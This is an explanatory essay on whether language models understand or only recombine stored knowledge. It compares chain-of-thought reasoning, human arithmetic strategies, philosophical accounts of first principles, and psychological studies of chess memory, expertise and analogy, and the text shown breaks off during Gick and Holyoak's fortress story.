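# Recombining Stored Knowledge, Reasoning from First Principles, and Whether AI Understands

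## The question and the terms it turns on

Language models, the programs inside systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary language, write software and have recently settled open problems in mathematics. People disagree about whether they understand any of it. Many critics say they don't, because a language model only recombines what it stored during training and real understanding takes something more. Critics usually identify this as first-principles reasoning, which means deriving an answer from basic principles without relying on remembered cases or solutions. Much of their argument is about people, since they assume that people who understand something do more than combine what they remember.

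In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, two researchers disagree about whether AI models reason. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the newest models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training material. He places this "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck, who works on such models at OpenAI, told the magazine, "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would."

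Bubeck was talking about a result on a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangements came from a rescaled square grid, and in them the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. The model was a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics, and it used tools that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew well but that nobody had expected to help with this problem.

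Kambhampati does not contest any of that. "We are in wondrous times," he said of the proof, but he disputes the account of how the model arrived at it. Bubeck replied that anyone can read the model's working because OpenAI published it. According to Quanta Magazine, though, OpenAI published a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model, and the company has kept the raw working of its models private since 2024. The document Bubeck cites is therefore indirect evidence of how the model reached the proof.

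### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic, and the numbers it calculates with are its weights. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains that the weights start out random. The network calculates a result from the data it receives, and where the result is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights. After enough rounds, the results are mostly right. The training data are the text and other material used in this process.

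A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Kambhampati (2024) notes in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that the model behind the original ChatGPT predicted each token from roughly the 3,000 before it. To write an answer, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

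The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers do this training in stages. They first pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. They then refine the model in post-training, partly by training it on chosen examples and partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

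After training, a developer has a very long list of numbers, not a library of texts. Kambhampati points out that a database returns exactly the record someone put in, whereas a language model generates a likely continuation word by word and cannot guarantee that it will reproduce even a text it was trained on. He adds that such models have almost as much trouble memorising exactly as people do. Models also retain things more general than sentences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that trains on enough 19th-century Romantic poetry and can then write new poems in that style. So when critics talk about what a model has stored, they may mean a passage, a fact, a style or a method, and which one they mean matters a good deal.

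### Reasoning models and the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. The technique began in 2022, when researchers found that a model did better on simple logic and math problems if the prompt included worked examples or just asked it to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write this text without being asked. Kambhampati and Bubeck disagree about these newer models, which are called reasoning models.

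The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought immediately answered "a sugar cube", then accounted for the colour by supposing that the cube was in coffee. A reasoning model took the clues one at a time, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, found that the pencil and candle fitted only loosely, and answered "a coffee bean".

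Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to reading a model's intermediate text as a record of thinking because of how the model is trained. The model receives a question, writes its intermediate text and gives an answer, which a separate program checks. Training then changes the weights to make text ending in correct answers more likely and text ending in wrong ones less likely. Typically, nothing in the procedure checks the steps in between. In their view, a model that prints "aha" halfway through has not had a sudden realisation, because the only change for the next round of calculation is that the text is one token longer.

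Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, summarized what is known for Quanta Magazine: chains of thought improve a model's answers, their words do not necessarily match what happens inside the model, and much of the text is unnecessary. On the last point, the magazine cites Weiyan Shi and co-authors, who found in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some leading open models had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Such findings come mostly from smaller or older models whose internals researchers can examine, and they may not hold for the best current models.

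Kambhampati suggests that a chain of thought works the way muttering does when someone is trying to remember something. The words need not describe a line of reasoning as long as they help bring the answer to mind. If he is right, the text aids retrieval, which means producing an answer already in memory with little or no further working. Bubeck would call the same text the reasoning itself. "Retrieval" and "reasoning" are hard to apply to a proof in algebraic number theory, so a sum is a better place to start.

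### Four ways to add 36 and 59

A person who adds 36 and 59 by recalling that the answer is 95 is using retrieval, which is rare for sums this size. Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, gave 48 students in Jerusalem 48 pairs of two-digit numbers each to add, and asked after each sum how they had done it. The students reported recalling the whole answer in about 0.1% of cases. Most adults do know smaller sums from memory, such as 3 + 6 = 9.

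Another way is to start from an easier sum nearby. Since 36 + 60 is 96 and 59 is one less than 60, the answer is 95. This is a small case of recombination, which means producing something new by putting together stored facts, methods or examples. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, describe the same move on 48 + 25, where one adds 50 and 25 and takes off 2. Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, suggest that adults may turn 8 + 9 into 8 + 10 − 1. The Jerusalem students rounded the second number up and subtracted the excess on 12% of the sums that needed a carry, where this saves the most work, but on only 1% of those that did not.

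The carrying rule taught in school is another way to find the answer. You add the units, 6 + 9 = 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Then you add the tens with the carried 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. The rule is a principle in the sense used here, a general rule that covers many cases, including ones a person has never met. It works for any two whole numbers. Most of the students used a similar method, adding the units and the tens separately and then joining the two results, and they did so on 56% of all trials. Ashkenazi and Najjar call this method "columnar retrieval" because the student applies a general scheme and fills it in with small sums from memory. Having a general method did not prevent mistakes. On sums with a carry, the group with less anxiety about mathematics gave the right answer 78% of the time and the more anxious group 73%.

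Finally, one can derive the sum from the definition of addition. The definition has two clauses, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) traces to Hermann Grassmann in 1861:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

Since 59 is 58 + 1, the sum 36 + 59 equals (36 + 58) + 1 by the clause for y + 1. The same clause turns 36 + 58 into (36 + 57) + 1, and so on. After 59 steps we have 36 + 0, with 59 ones still to add. The clause for zero gives 36 + 0 = 36, and adding the ones back one at a time gives 37, 38, 39 and eventually 95. This is the same as counting up 59 places from 36. It is slow, and adults don't usually add this way, but it needs no table of sums and no rule about columns.

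Of the four, this comes nearest to what people mean by first principles, and it is also close to what beginners do. *Materials count*, a study of young children's addition, describes the usual progression. To add 4 and 3, a child at first counts out 4, counts out 3 and then counts them all. Later the child starts from 4 and counts on three places. Only after that do recalling sums and breaking them into easier ones become the main methods. A child who counts on may not know that a definition justifies it, so this is not yet a derivation. Still, as children get better at arithmetic, they generally remember more and count less, which counts against treating reliance on memory as a sign that understanding is missing.

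Carrying and deriving the sum also rely on memory. To carry, one must remember the procedure and that 6 + 9 is 15. To derive the sum by counting, one must remember the two clauses of the definition and the order of the numbers. All four methods therefore use something stored, but they differ in what is stored and how many sums it covers. The definition can be used to work out any sum, whereas the remembered answer 95 covers only this one.

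The boundaries between them are also not sharp. One shortcut for 36 + 59 is to work out 36 + 60 = 96 and subtract 1. This works because 60 is 59 + 1, so by the definition of addition 36 + 60 equals (36 + 59) + 1, which makes 36 + 59 one less than 96. The shortcut uses the same clause of the definition as the long derivation. A person who sees this has a reason for the shortcut, but someone who picked it up as a trick will also say 95.

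A correct answer doesn't show whether it was recalled or worked out. Ashkenazi and Najjar had to ask their students how they reached their answers and trust what they said. Kambhampati concedes that it is hard to tell whether a system or a person is remembering a solution or working it out from scratch. His example is the old interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have tested analytical skill the first time anyone asked it but now mostly tests whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model has been trained on more of these questions than any candidate has studied, so a correct answer from a model is even weaker evidence of reasoning. Finding out how a model adds 36 and 59 requires measurements inside the network.

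### The inference in dispute

The argument that language models do not understand has two premises. The first is that they recombine what they have stored, and the second is that recombining what one has stored is not understanding.

Few critics put it that bluntly. Kambhampati's claim is about reasoning and planning, and he speaks of retrieval more often than of recombining. Mitchell argued in 2024, in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, that the core of understanding is reliably doing the right thing in a new situation. She said that models failed at this, and that people manage it by carrying their concepts over to new situations through analogy and metaphor. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that AI memorises countless rules and applies them as best it can, without a stable picture of the world behind them.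 His complaint differs from the other two, because he thinks the models do have rules but that the rules do not cohere. He also said that his field has no consensus on what it would mean for something to understand.

Still, each of them measures the model against a person, the three-sentence version most of all. Its middle sentence does not mention machines, so if recombining rules out understanding, it rules it out for the student who turned 59 into 60 and took off 1. Defenders of the models therefore reply that people recombine too, and that recombining cannot by itself show a lack of understanding. A critic can answer that the student has something further that a model lacks, such as the ability to say why the 1 comes off. That claim needs evidence about both people and models. Kambhampati's standard is the ability to establish from first principles that one's hunch is correct. By that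 standard, a student who takes 1 off 96 and cannot say why has not reasoned about the sum either.

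## What it means to reason from first principles

Kambhampati's standard requires a derivation from first principles, a phrase people use for several activities. A geometer who proves a theorem from axioms is reasoning from first principles. People say the same of a physicist who predicts an outcome from a general law without looking up similar cases, and of an engineer who rejects an industry's usual figure and calculates a new one. Someone who is good at one of these can be very bad at the others.

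### Proof from axioms

The oldest version of the idea comes from Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*. On his account, we properly know a fact when we know its cause and know that it could not be otherwise. We reach such knowledge by demonstration, a deduction from true premises that we know better than the conclusion and that give its cause. If every premise needed its own demonstration, the chain of proof would either go back forever, so that nobody could complete it, or come round in a circle. Aristotle points out that a circular proof amounts to saying that if A is so, then A is so, and anything could be proved that way. He concludes that we must know some premises without demonstrating them, and these are the first principles.

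Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek geometry textbook from about 300 BC, became the model for this way of working. It begins with definitions, postulates about what one can draw, and "common notions", such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The first proposition constructs a triangle with three equal sides on a given line AB. Draw one circle centred on A that passes through B and another centred on B that passes through A, and let C be a point where they cross. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second. Since AC and BC both equal AB, they equal each other.

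Euclid gives a reason for every step except the claim that the two circles cross. His postulates don't guarantee this, and readers accept it because they can see it in the diagram. Mathematicians stated the missing axiom only in the nineteenth century. Until then, people who thought they were deducing everything from Euclid's axioms were also relying on what circles look like.

René Descartes wanted starting points that nobody could doubt. In the *Meditations* of 1641, he set aside every belief that could possibly be false, including what his senses told him and even arithmetic, and found he could not doubt that he existed as long as he was thinking. Few famous arguments come closer to starting from nothing. Yet three years later, in the *Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes granted that a person must already know what thought, existence and certainty are, and that whatever thinks must exist.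 He said he had left these out because they were too simple to need listing.

### General laws in place of past cases

Suppose you drop a stone from a height of 20 metres and want to know how long it will take to land. You could recall timing a similar drop, or you could use the law for falling bodies, in which the time is the square root of twice the height divided by the strength of gravity. Gravity is about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth, which gives about 2 seconds, and about 1.6 on the Moon, which gives about 5 seconds. Someone who remembers only drops on Earth can't recall the answer for the Moon, but can calculate it from the law.

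Calculating a stone's fall from a physical law and the measured strength of gravity is first-principles reasoning in the sense that scientists usually intend. Its starting points differ from Aristotle's because gravity could have been stronger than it is, and nobody can discover its strength just by thinking. The calculation doesn't require memories of particular stones, but the person doing it still needs to remember the law and the measured number.

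Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), went further and argued that all knowledge of causes comes from experience. His example is Adam, who even with perfect powers of reason could not have worked out from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would drown him. If Hume is right, a causal law summarizes which events have followed which in the past. Reasoning from laws and reasoning from cases then both draw on past experience, but differ in how much of it the reasoner has condensed into a general form. The example of the stone on the Moon shows that this difference is still large.

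### Doubting an inherited figure

Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla, gave the best-known example of the engineer's version in a 2012 interview. Battery packs had long cost about $600 per kilowatt-hour, and people in the business expected them to stay near that price. Musk asked what a battery is made of and what those materials cost. *First principles battery*, a set of notes on the argument, lists cobalt, nickel, aluminium, carbon, polymers to separate the parts, and a steel can. At London Metal Exchange prices, these come to $80 per kilowatt-hour. The other $520 was the cost of turning the materials into batteries, which a manufacturer might cut by finding cleverer ways to do it.

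Musk rejected one remembered number but relied on many others. The calculation requires knowing which materials go into a cell, how much of each is needed per kilowatt-hour of storage, and what each sells for. Other people spent decades working out the chemistry behind that list.

Prices also go out of date. EPRINC (2022), an energy research group in Washington, estimated that the lithium hydroxide, cobalt, nickel and manganese in a typical Tesla battery cost about $1,700 in 2017 and over $6,500 in May 2022. Lithium hydroxide rose from $16,813 to $80,750 a tonne, and a battery takes almost 140 pounds of it, so it accounts for roughly $4,000 of the increase. The notes' list of materials does not include it. The total price of the raw materials is also only a minimum, because they have to be processed. Power Technology reported that Drew Baglino, then a Tesla executive, told shareholders that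 about 35% of the cost of a cathode, one of a battery's two electrodes, came from transforming the metals into their final form.

Musk was still right to doubt the $600 price, since by the mid-2020s packs cost not much more than $100 per kilowatt-hour. He could go beyond doubting it and estimate a different price because the materials and their prices were already known.

### Where the starting points come from

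Hume thought that all the mind's creative power comes down to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience supply. When we imagine a golden mountain, we join the ideas of gold and a mountain, which we already had. He gave two reasons for this view. First, whenever we take a complicated idea apart, we find simple ones that copy something we once felt or perceived. Even the idea of God, he argued, comes from enlarging without limit the goodness and wisdom we notice in our own minds. Second, people who lack a sense lack the ideas that go with it, so someone blind from birth has no notion of colours.

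He then described an exception. A person who has seen every shade of blue except one, and who sees the others arranged from deepest to lightest, will notice a gap where the missing shade should be. Hume believed that the person could also supply the shade from imagination. *Argument against the Thesis*, a teaching page, explains why this is awkward for Hume. He counts each shade as a simple idea, so nobody can build the missing one out of other ideas, and the person has never seen it, so it is not a copy either.

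Hume thought the case of the missing shade of blue was too singular to justify changing his general rule. Johnson (1984), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra*, thinks it may well show that Hume's account of where ideas come from rests on a mistake, which Hume denied. Either way, the person who imagines the missing shade relies on the neighbouring shades and their order, which create the gap and fix where the new shade belongs. The case threatens the view that every new idea consists of old ideas joined together, since the person finds this one by continuing a pattern.

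Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz rejected the view that everything in the mind comes from the senses. His *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704 in reply to John Locke, argues that the senses give us only instances, and that no number of agreeing instances can show that something must always be so. Yet we know that the truths of arithmetic and geometry must always hold, so Leibniz concluded that the principles behind them are innate. Nelson (1989) gives another of the rationalists' supposed truths of reason, that every event must have a cause, and notes that Hume tried to explain that one by experience as well.

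Aristotle had argued against innate principles, saying it would be strange to have knowledge more accurate than any proof from birth and not notice it. He thought instead that we perceive things, some perceptions persist as memories, many memories of the same thing make up experience, and from experience we come to grasp something general. He compared this to a rout in battle, which ends when one soldier makes a stand, then another, until the formation is restored. Leibniz answered that innate principles are more like tendencies than thoughts. He compared them to veins in a block of marble that already mark out the figure of Hercules, though a sculptor still has to work to uncover it.

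No one in this dispute claims that a mind can reason from nothing. Aristotle says that all teaching by argument "proceeds from pre-existent knowledge", and Leibniz, who disagreed with Hume about where the principles come from, thought that we start with more, if anything.

### Why a rule cannot be one more premise

Suppose a reasoner does have all the axioms it needs. A short dialogue of 1895 by the logician and children's author Lewis Carroll shows that they would not be enough. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes the last step of Euclid's triangle proof:

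A: If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.

B: Two sides of this triangle each equal the remaining side.

Z: Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows, and challenges Achilles to use logic to make it accept Z. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept statement C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes it down. But the Tortoise then wants to know why anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. Achilles needs a statement D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and after that an E. When the narrator comes back months later, the notebook is nearly full, and by the Tortoise's count they have reached step one thousand and one.

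Every statement that Achilles adds is true, but none of them helps, because the Tortoise only adds sentences to the list and never draws a conclusion from them. According to Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the philosopher Peter Winch took the lesson to be that learning to infer is "learning to do something". The same entry mentions a 1999 review by Isashiki Takahiro, who judged that all earlier solutions had failed and then offered another, so there is no settled diagnosis. Still, a reasoning machine needs at least one rule that is a procedure it carries out, because a rule stored in its memory as one more statement will do nothing.

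In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. They stored the axioms as a list of expressions in the computer's memory, separate from the rules for deriving one expression from another, which were part of the program itself.

### The size of the search

A reasoner with axioms and rules of inference still has to choose which step to take. If a problem takes 20 steps to solve and there are 10 options at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences. A computer that checks a billion sequences every second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

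Now suppose the solver remembers one result that lies exactly halfway. That leaves two problems of 10 moves, each with 10^10 sequences, and the same computer can check all 2 × 10^10 in 20 seconds. Four remembered results, evenly spaced, leave five stretches of 4 moves and only 50,000 sequences. Unreliable memory also helps. If the solver tried a million wrong halfway points before the right one, it would check about 2 × 10^16 sequences, 5,000 times fewer than a search without any memory.

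Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, measured this effect in the Logic Theorist program. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of one chapter in order. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, including theorem 2.12, which it proved in one step in about ten seconds. After they erased the stored theorems, the program failed to prove 2.12. When they gave it back just one earlier theorem, it found a three-step proof after fifteen minutes.

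The program had the same axioms and rules each time. It could in principle derive again everything they had erased, so the failure was not caused by missing principles. Their computer ran about 15,000 operations a second, and a modern one would have no trouble with theorem 2.12. But with 10 choices at every move, a computer that is a million times faster can search only six moves further in the same time.

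### Searching without knowing the subject

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Plato answered that we recollect it from a previous existence. Newell and Simon (1976) answered instead that you need a way to recognise a solution and a way to generate candidates. The difficulty is generating good candidates early, and they spent years on methods for doing this that would work in any subject.

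The best known of these is means-ends analysis, which they built into a program called the General Problem Solver. You compare where you are with where you want to be, pick out a difference, apply an operation that reduces it, and repeat. Suppose you want to turn the equation 7x + 3 = 2x + 18 into the form "x = a number". The right side has an unwanted 2x, so you subtract 2x from both sides, which gives 5x + 3 = 18. The left side has an unwanted 3, so you subtract 3 from both sides, which gives 5x = 15. Dividing both sides by 5 gives x = 3.

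A solver can do this without remembering a similar equation, and it is the nearest thing in the literature to solving a problem without knowledge of the subject. The solver must still know that an equation keeps its solution when you do the same thing to both sides. The method is general, but the solver also needs to know from algebra which operation removes which difference.

Algebra also makes the method look more effective than it is, because each stage has one obvious move. In most problems several moves look promising at each stage, so the number of possible sequences multiplies with every move. Newell and Simon call such techniques "weak methods" and say that choosing moves selectively usually only postpones this growth. If a good sense of direction cuts the options per move from 10 to 3, a 20-move problem shrinks from 10^20 sequences to about 3.5 billion, but a 40-move problem still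 has about 10^19.

Newell and Simon illustrated the contrast with chess. Grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred lines of play, while the programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million and played worse. Newell and Simon attributed a large part of the masters' skill to about 50,000 stored patterns, each with a suggested response. They also thought brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess, which proved too pessimistic. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. But Deep Blue also used a library of openings and a scoring formula that its designers had refined with help from grandmasters, so it was not searching from the rules alone.

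People do use weak methods, mostly when they are new to a subject. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) describe novices using means-ends analysis, where keeping track of the differences takes up the attention they would need to notice what kind of problem they have. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, judges that Newell and Simon's search for general strategies failed. He thinks their description of people searching through possibilities is still the best account of how anyone handles an unfamiliar problem, but that it is seriously incomplete because it does not explain where people get their way of representing the problem or their ideas about which moves to try.

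### What is stored, and how general it is

If everyone who reasons uses something stored, we learn little from finding that a language model does too. It is more useful to ask what the reasoner has stored, how general it is and how the reasoner uses it. The $600 battery price and the price of nickel are both stored facts, but Musk got further by reasoning from the price of nickel. Use matters separately from generality, because the Tortoise has a fully general principle in the notebook and still draws no conclusion from it.

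It can be hard to tell from someone's answers whether their reasoning is general. Aristotle imagines someone who proves separately for equilateral triangles, isosceles triangles, and triangles with no equal sides that the angles add up to two right angles. Together the proofs cover every triangle, but Aristotle says this person still doesn't know the property belongs to triangles as such, because none of the proofs shows that being a triangle is what makes it true. Yet a student with these three proofs will give the same answer about any triangle as a student with one general proof.

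## How people solve problems with what they remember

Psychologists study how people reach their answers by timing them, asking them to think aloud, and changing a problem in ways that should matter only to someone who relies on memory.

### What chess masters see

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them. He also found that masters could look at a position for about five seconds and then set up nearly all of it from memory.

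Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. When the positions came from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces over the board at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

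A better memory would have helped the master on the random boards too, so Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered groups of pieces where the beginner remembered single ones. They called each group a chunk, a familiar pattern that a person stores and recalls as one item. To find the chunks, they filmed the players and measured the pauses between pieces. Pieces that followed each other within two seconds tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a colour. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related little more often than chance. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of just three types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders.

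The master recognised four of nine extra positions within a second, but recalled almost the same share of pieces from those (83%) as from the rest (79%), so the master was not simply remembering whole games. Chase and Simon expected everyone to recall about the same number of chunks and the master's to be larger, but the master also recalled more of them, 7.7 per board to the beginner's 5.3. They suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or might fill in some pieces from knowing how such positions usually look.

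Chase and Simon tested only one player at each level, so they could easily have missed a small difference on the random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's, in which the master placed two pieces correctly and the beginner three. The advantage is small on random boards, where players rated 400 points higher recall about one more piece, compared with about five more on real positions. Gobet and Simon think a master knows so many patterns that a few appear on a random board by chance. They built a computer model that learned patterns only from real games, and its recall of random boards also improved as it learned more.

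Experts also remember scrambled material better than novices in fields outside chess, including music, programming and sport. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found this advantage in 49 of the 55 experiments they gathered. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for the tendency of weak results to go unpublished.

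A chess master's stored patterns are also surprisingly specific. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that players recalled positions from real games less well when the board was flipped from left to right. Flipping the board leaves every attack and defence in place, so players who had stored only general relations, such as "this pawn defends that bishop", should have recalled both versions equally well. Gobet and Simon concluded that a chunk consists of particular pieces on particular squares, and their results fit Newell and Simon's estimate of 50,000 stored patterns.

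Recalling a position is different from choosing a good move, and masters might remember boards well merely as a side effect of years of play. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that looking ahead matters more to chess skill than recognising patterns. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* replies that Holding's theory lacks mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply. De Groot's finding that masters consider better moves than other players, but no more of them, gives this reply some support, since masters must have some way of finding good moves other than considering more of them.

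### Sorting physics problems

Chess masters remember patterns of pieces on particular squares, but experts in other fields store their knowledge in a more general form. This is easier to see if we separate a problem's surface (its wording, names and numbers) from its structure (the relations that determine the answer).

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. Both sets of students made between eight and nine groups on average, and their second sorting closely matched their first.

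The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them. All eight grouped a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disk, and seven of the eight put together two problems about blocks on sloping planes. The doctoral students grouped problems by physical law. Six of the eight paired two very different-looking problems because both can be solved using conservation of energy. They also took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30, so they weren't just reacting to a familiar picture.

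Chi and her co-authors then wrote 20 new problems in which problems with the same objects required different laws. Two of the problems differed only in the question at the end. One beginner grouped two problems as "conservation of energy" that mention energy but require the conservation of momentum. A physics professor, who had already spent a good deal of time thinking about how to solve the problems, sorted all but one of the 20 by the law the researchers had in mind. A fourth-year undergraduate used the laws but still separated some problems because their objects differed.

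The comparison includes only one person at each of these levels. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to reproduce the broader result often fail, because whether sorting separates experts from novices depends heavily on the problems chosen. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, also got results that contrast with the original study's. It is safer to say that some physicists sort problems by law and some beginners sort them by object than to claim a fixed difference between the two groups.

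Even so, remembering and reasoning from principles are hard to separate in the case of the doctoral students. A physicist who reads about a block sliding down a slope and thinks "energy" has recalled a principle before calculating anything.

### From working out to recalling

Children who add 4 and 3 by counting eventually just remember that the answer is 7. In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed that many skills develop this way. In his account, you store a separate memory each time you solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, you try to work out the answer and remember it at the same time, and you use whichever answer comes first. Early on you have few memories, so you usually work out the answer before you can remember it. With practice you store more memories, so you are more likely to recall one quickly.

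The theory also predicts how much faster people should get with practice. Suppose that a single memory takes 12 seconds to come back on average, with exponentially distributed times, and that working out the answer takes 3 seconds. The quickest of several independent memories then takes, on average, 12 seconds divided by the number of memories. That is 3 seconds with four memories, the same as working out the answer, 1 second with 12, and half a second with 24. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why practice helps a great deal early on and less and less later.

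Logan and Stuart Klapp tested the idea in 1991 by asking people to judge whether statements such as "A + 2 = C" are true. Beginners count through the alphabet, so adding 5 takes them longer than adding 2. After enough practice on the same items, the size of the number hardly matters. But when Logan and Klapp changed the letters, people went back to counting. Practice had taught them particular answers without making them much faster at counting through the alphabet. People who memorised the answers instead could reach the same stage in a single session.

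Ishita Dasgupta and Samuel Gershman described a more flexible kind of reuse in a 2021 article, *Memory as a Computational Resource*. They start from a standard programming technique, storing the result of a calculation in case the program needs it again, and argue that people do something similar in mental arithmetic, mental imagery, planning and judging probabilities. Someone who has just worked out that 17 × 24 is 408 can find 17 × 25 by recalling that answer and adding 17 to get 425, instead of starting again.

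In 2018, Dasgupta, Gershman and two colleagues tested whether people reuse earlier reasoning when they judge probabilities. They asked people two questions in a row about which objects were likely to appear in a scene. The framing of the first question shifted answers to the second, but only when the questions were related. People seemed to carry over a summary of what they had worked out the first time, along with any error in it.

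These findings make retrieval and reasoning harder to separate, because a person may remember an answer that they worked out earlier and could work out again if they forgot it.

### When a remembered method gets in the way

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a set of puzzles about measuring out a given amount of water with three unmarked jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, you can measure 100 units by filling the 127-unit jar, then using it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

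After several puzzles that need this method, you get jars of 23, 49 and 3 and have to measure 20. The method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but you could also fill the 23 jar and pour off 3. Luchins found that people who had practised the long method often kept using it, while people without that practice saw the short one.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tried this with 81 undergraduates, varying the amount of practice. Of those who had no practice puzzles, 76% used the short method on both of the first two puzzles that allowed it. The figure was 22% after one practice puzzle and 7% after forty. Luchins had said, apparently without testing it properly, that practice beyond the first puzzle made no difference. The full results suggest this was wrong.

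Crooks and McNeil also included a puzzle that the long method can't solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, and the only solution is 28 − 3. Without practice, 95% of students solved it, but only 43% did after forty practice puzzles. By then they were quick with the long method, taking about 18 seconds on their last practice puzzle, compared with 41 seconds for those who had done only five.

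Any of these students could have subtracted 3 from 28, but the method they remembered kept them from looking for another. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), when Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution. Trying what worked before is still sensible, and it gives a correct answer to the puzzle with the 23-unit jar. But, as Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues put it, "Past experience is necessarily misleading part of the time."

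### The general and the doctor

The water puzzles are all of one kind, so a remembered method needs only new numbers. People can also use a remembered case that looks quite different from the new problem. This is called analogy, and it works by matching the structure of the new problem (the target) to that of the remembered one (the source). Most research on analogy grew out of a problem by the German psychologist Karl Duncker.

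A patient will die of a stomach tumour unless it is destroyed, and a doctor can't operate. A certain kind of ray will destroy the tumour if it is strong enough, but at that strength it will also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through. Weaker rays harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. What can the doctor do?

The best answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up to full strength only where they meet. Two of Duncker's 42 subjects found this answer, and he had to prompt both. Of the 42, 29% suggested sending the rays down an existing passage such as the throat, and 40% suggested some kind of operation. Part of the difficulty is that people don't think of a ray as something they can divide. More of them found the answer when Duncker wrote "particles" instead.

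In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether a story about a different subject would help people solve a problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads radiate from the fortress, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all reach the fortress at the same time.

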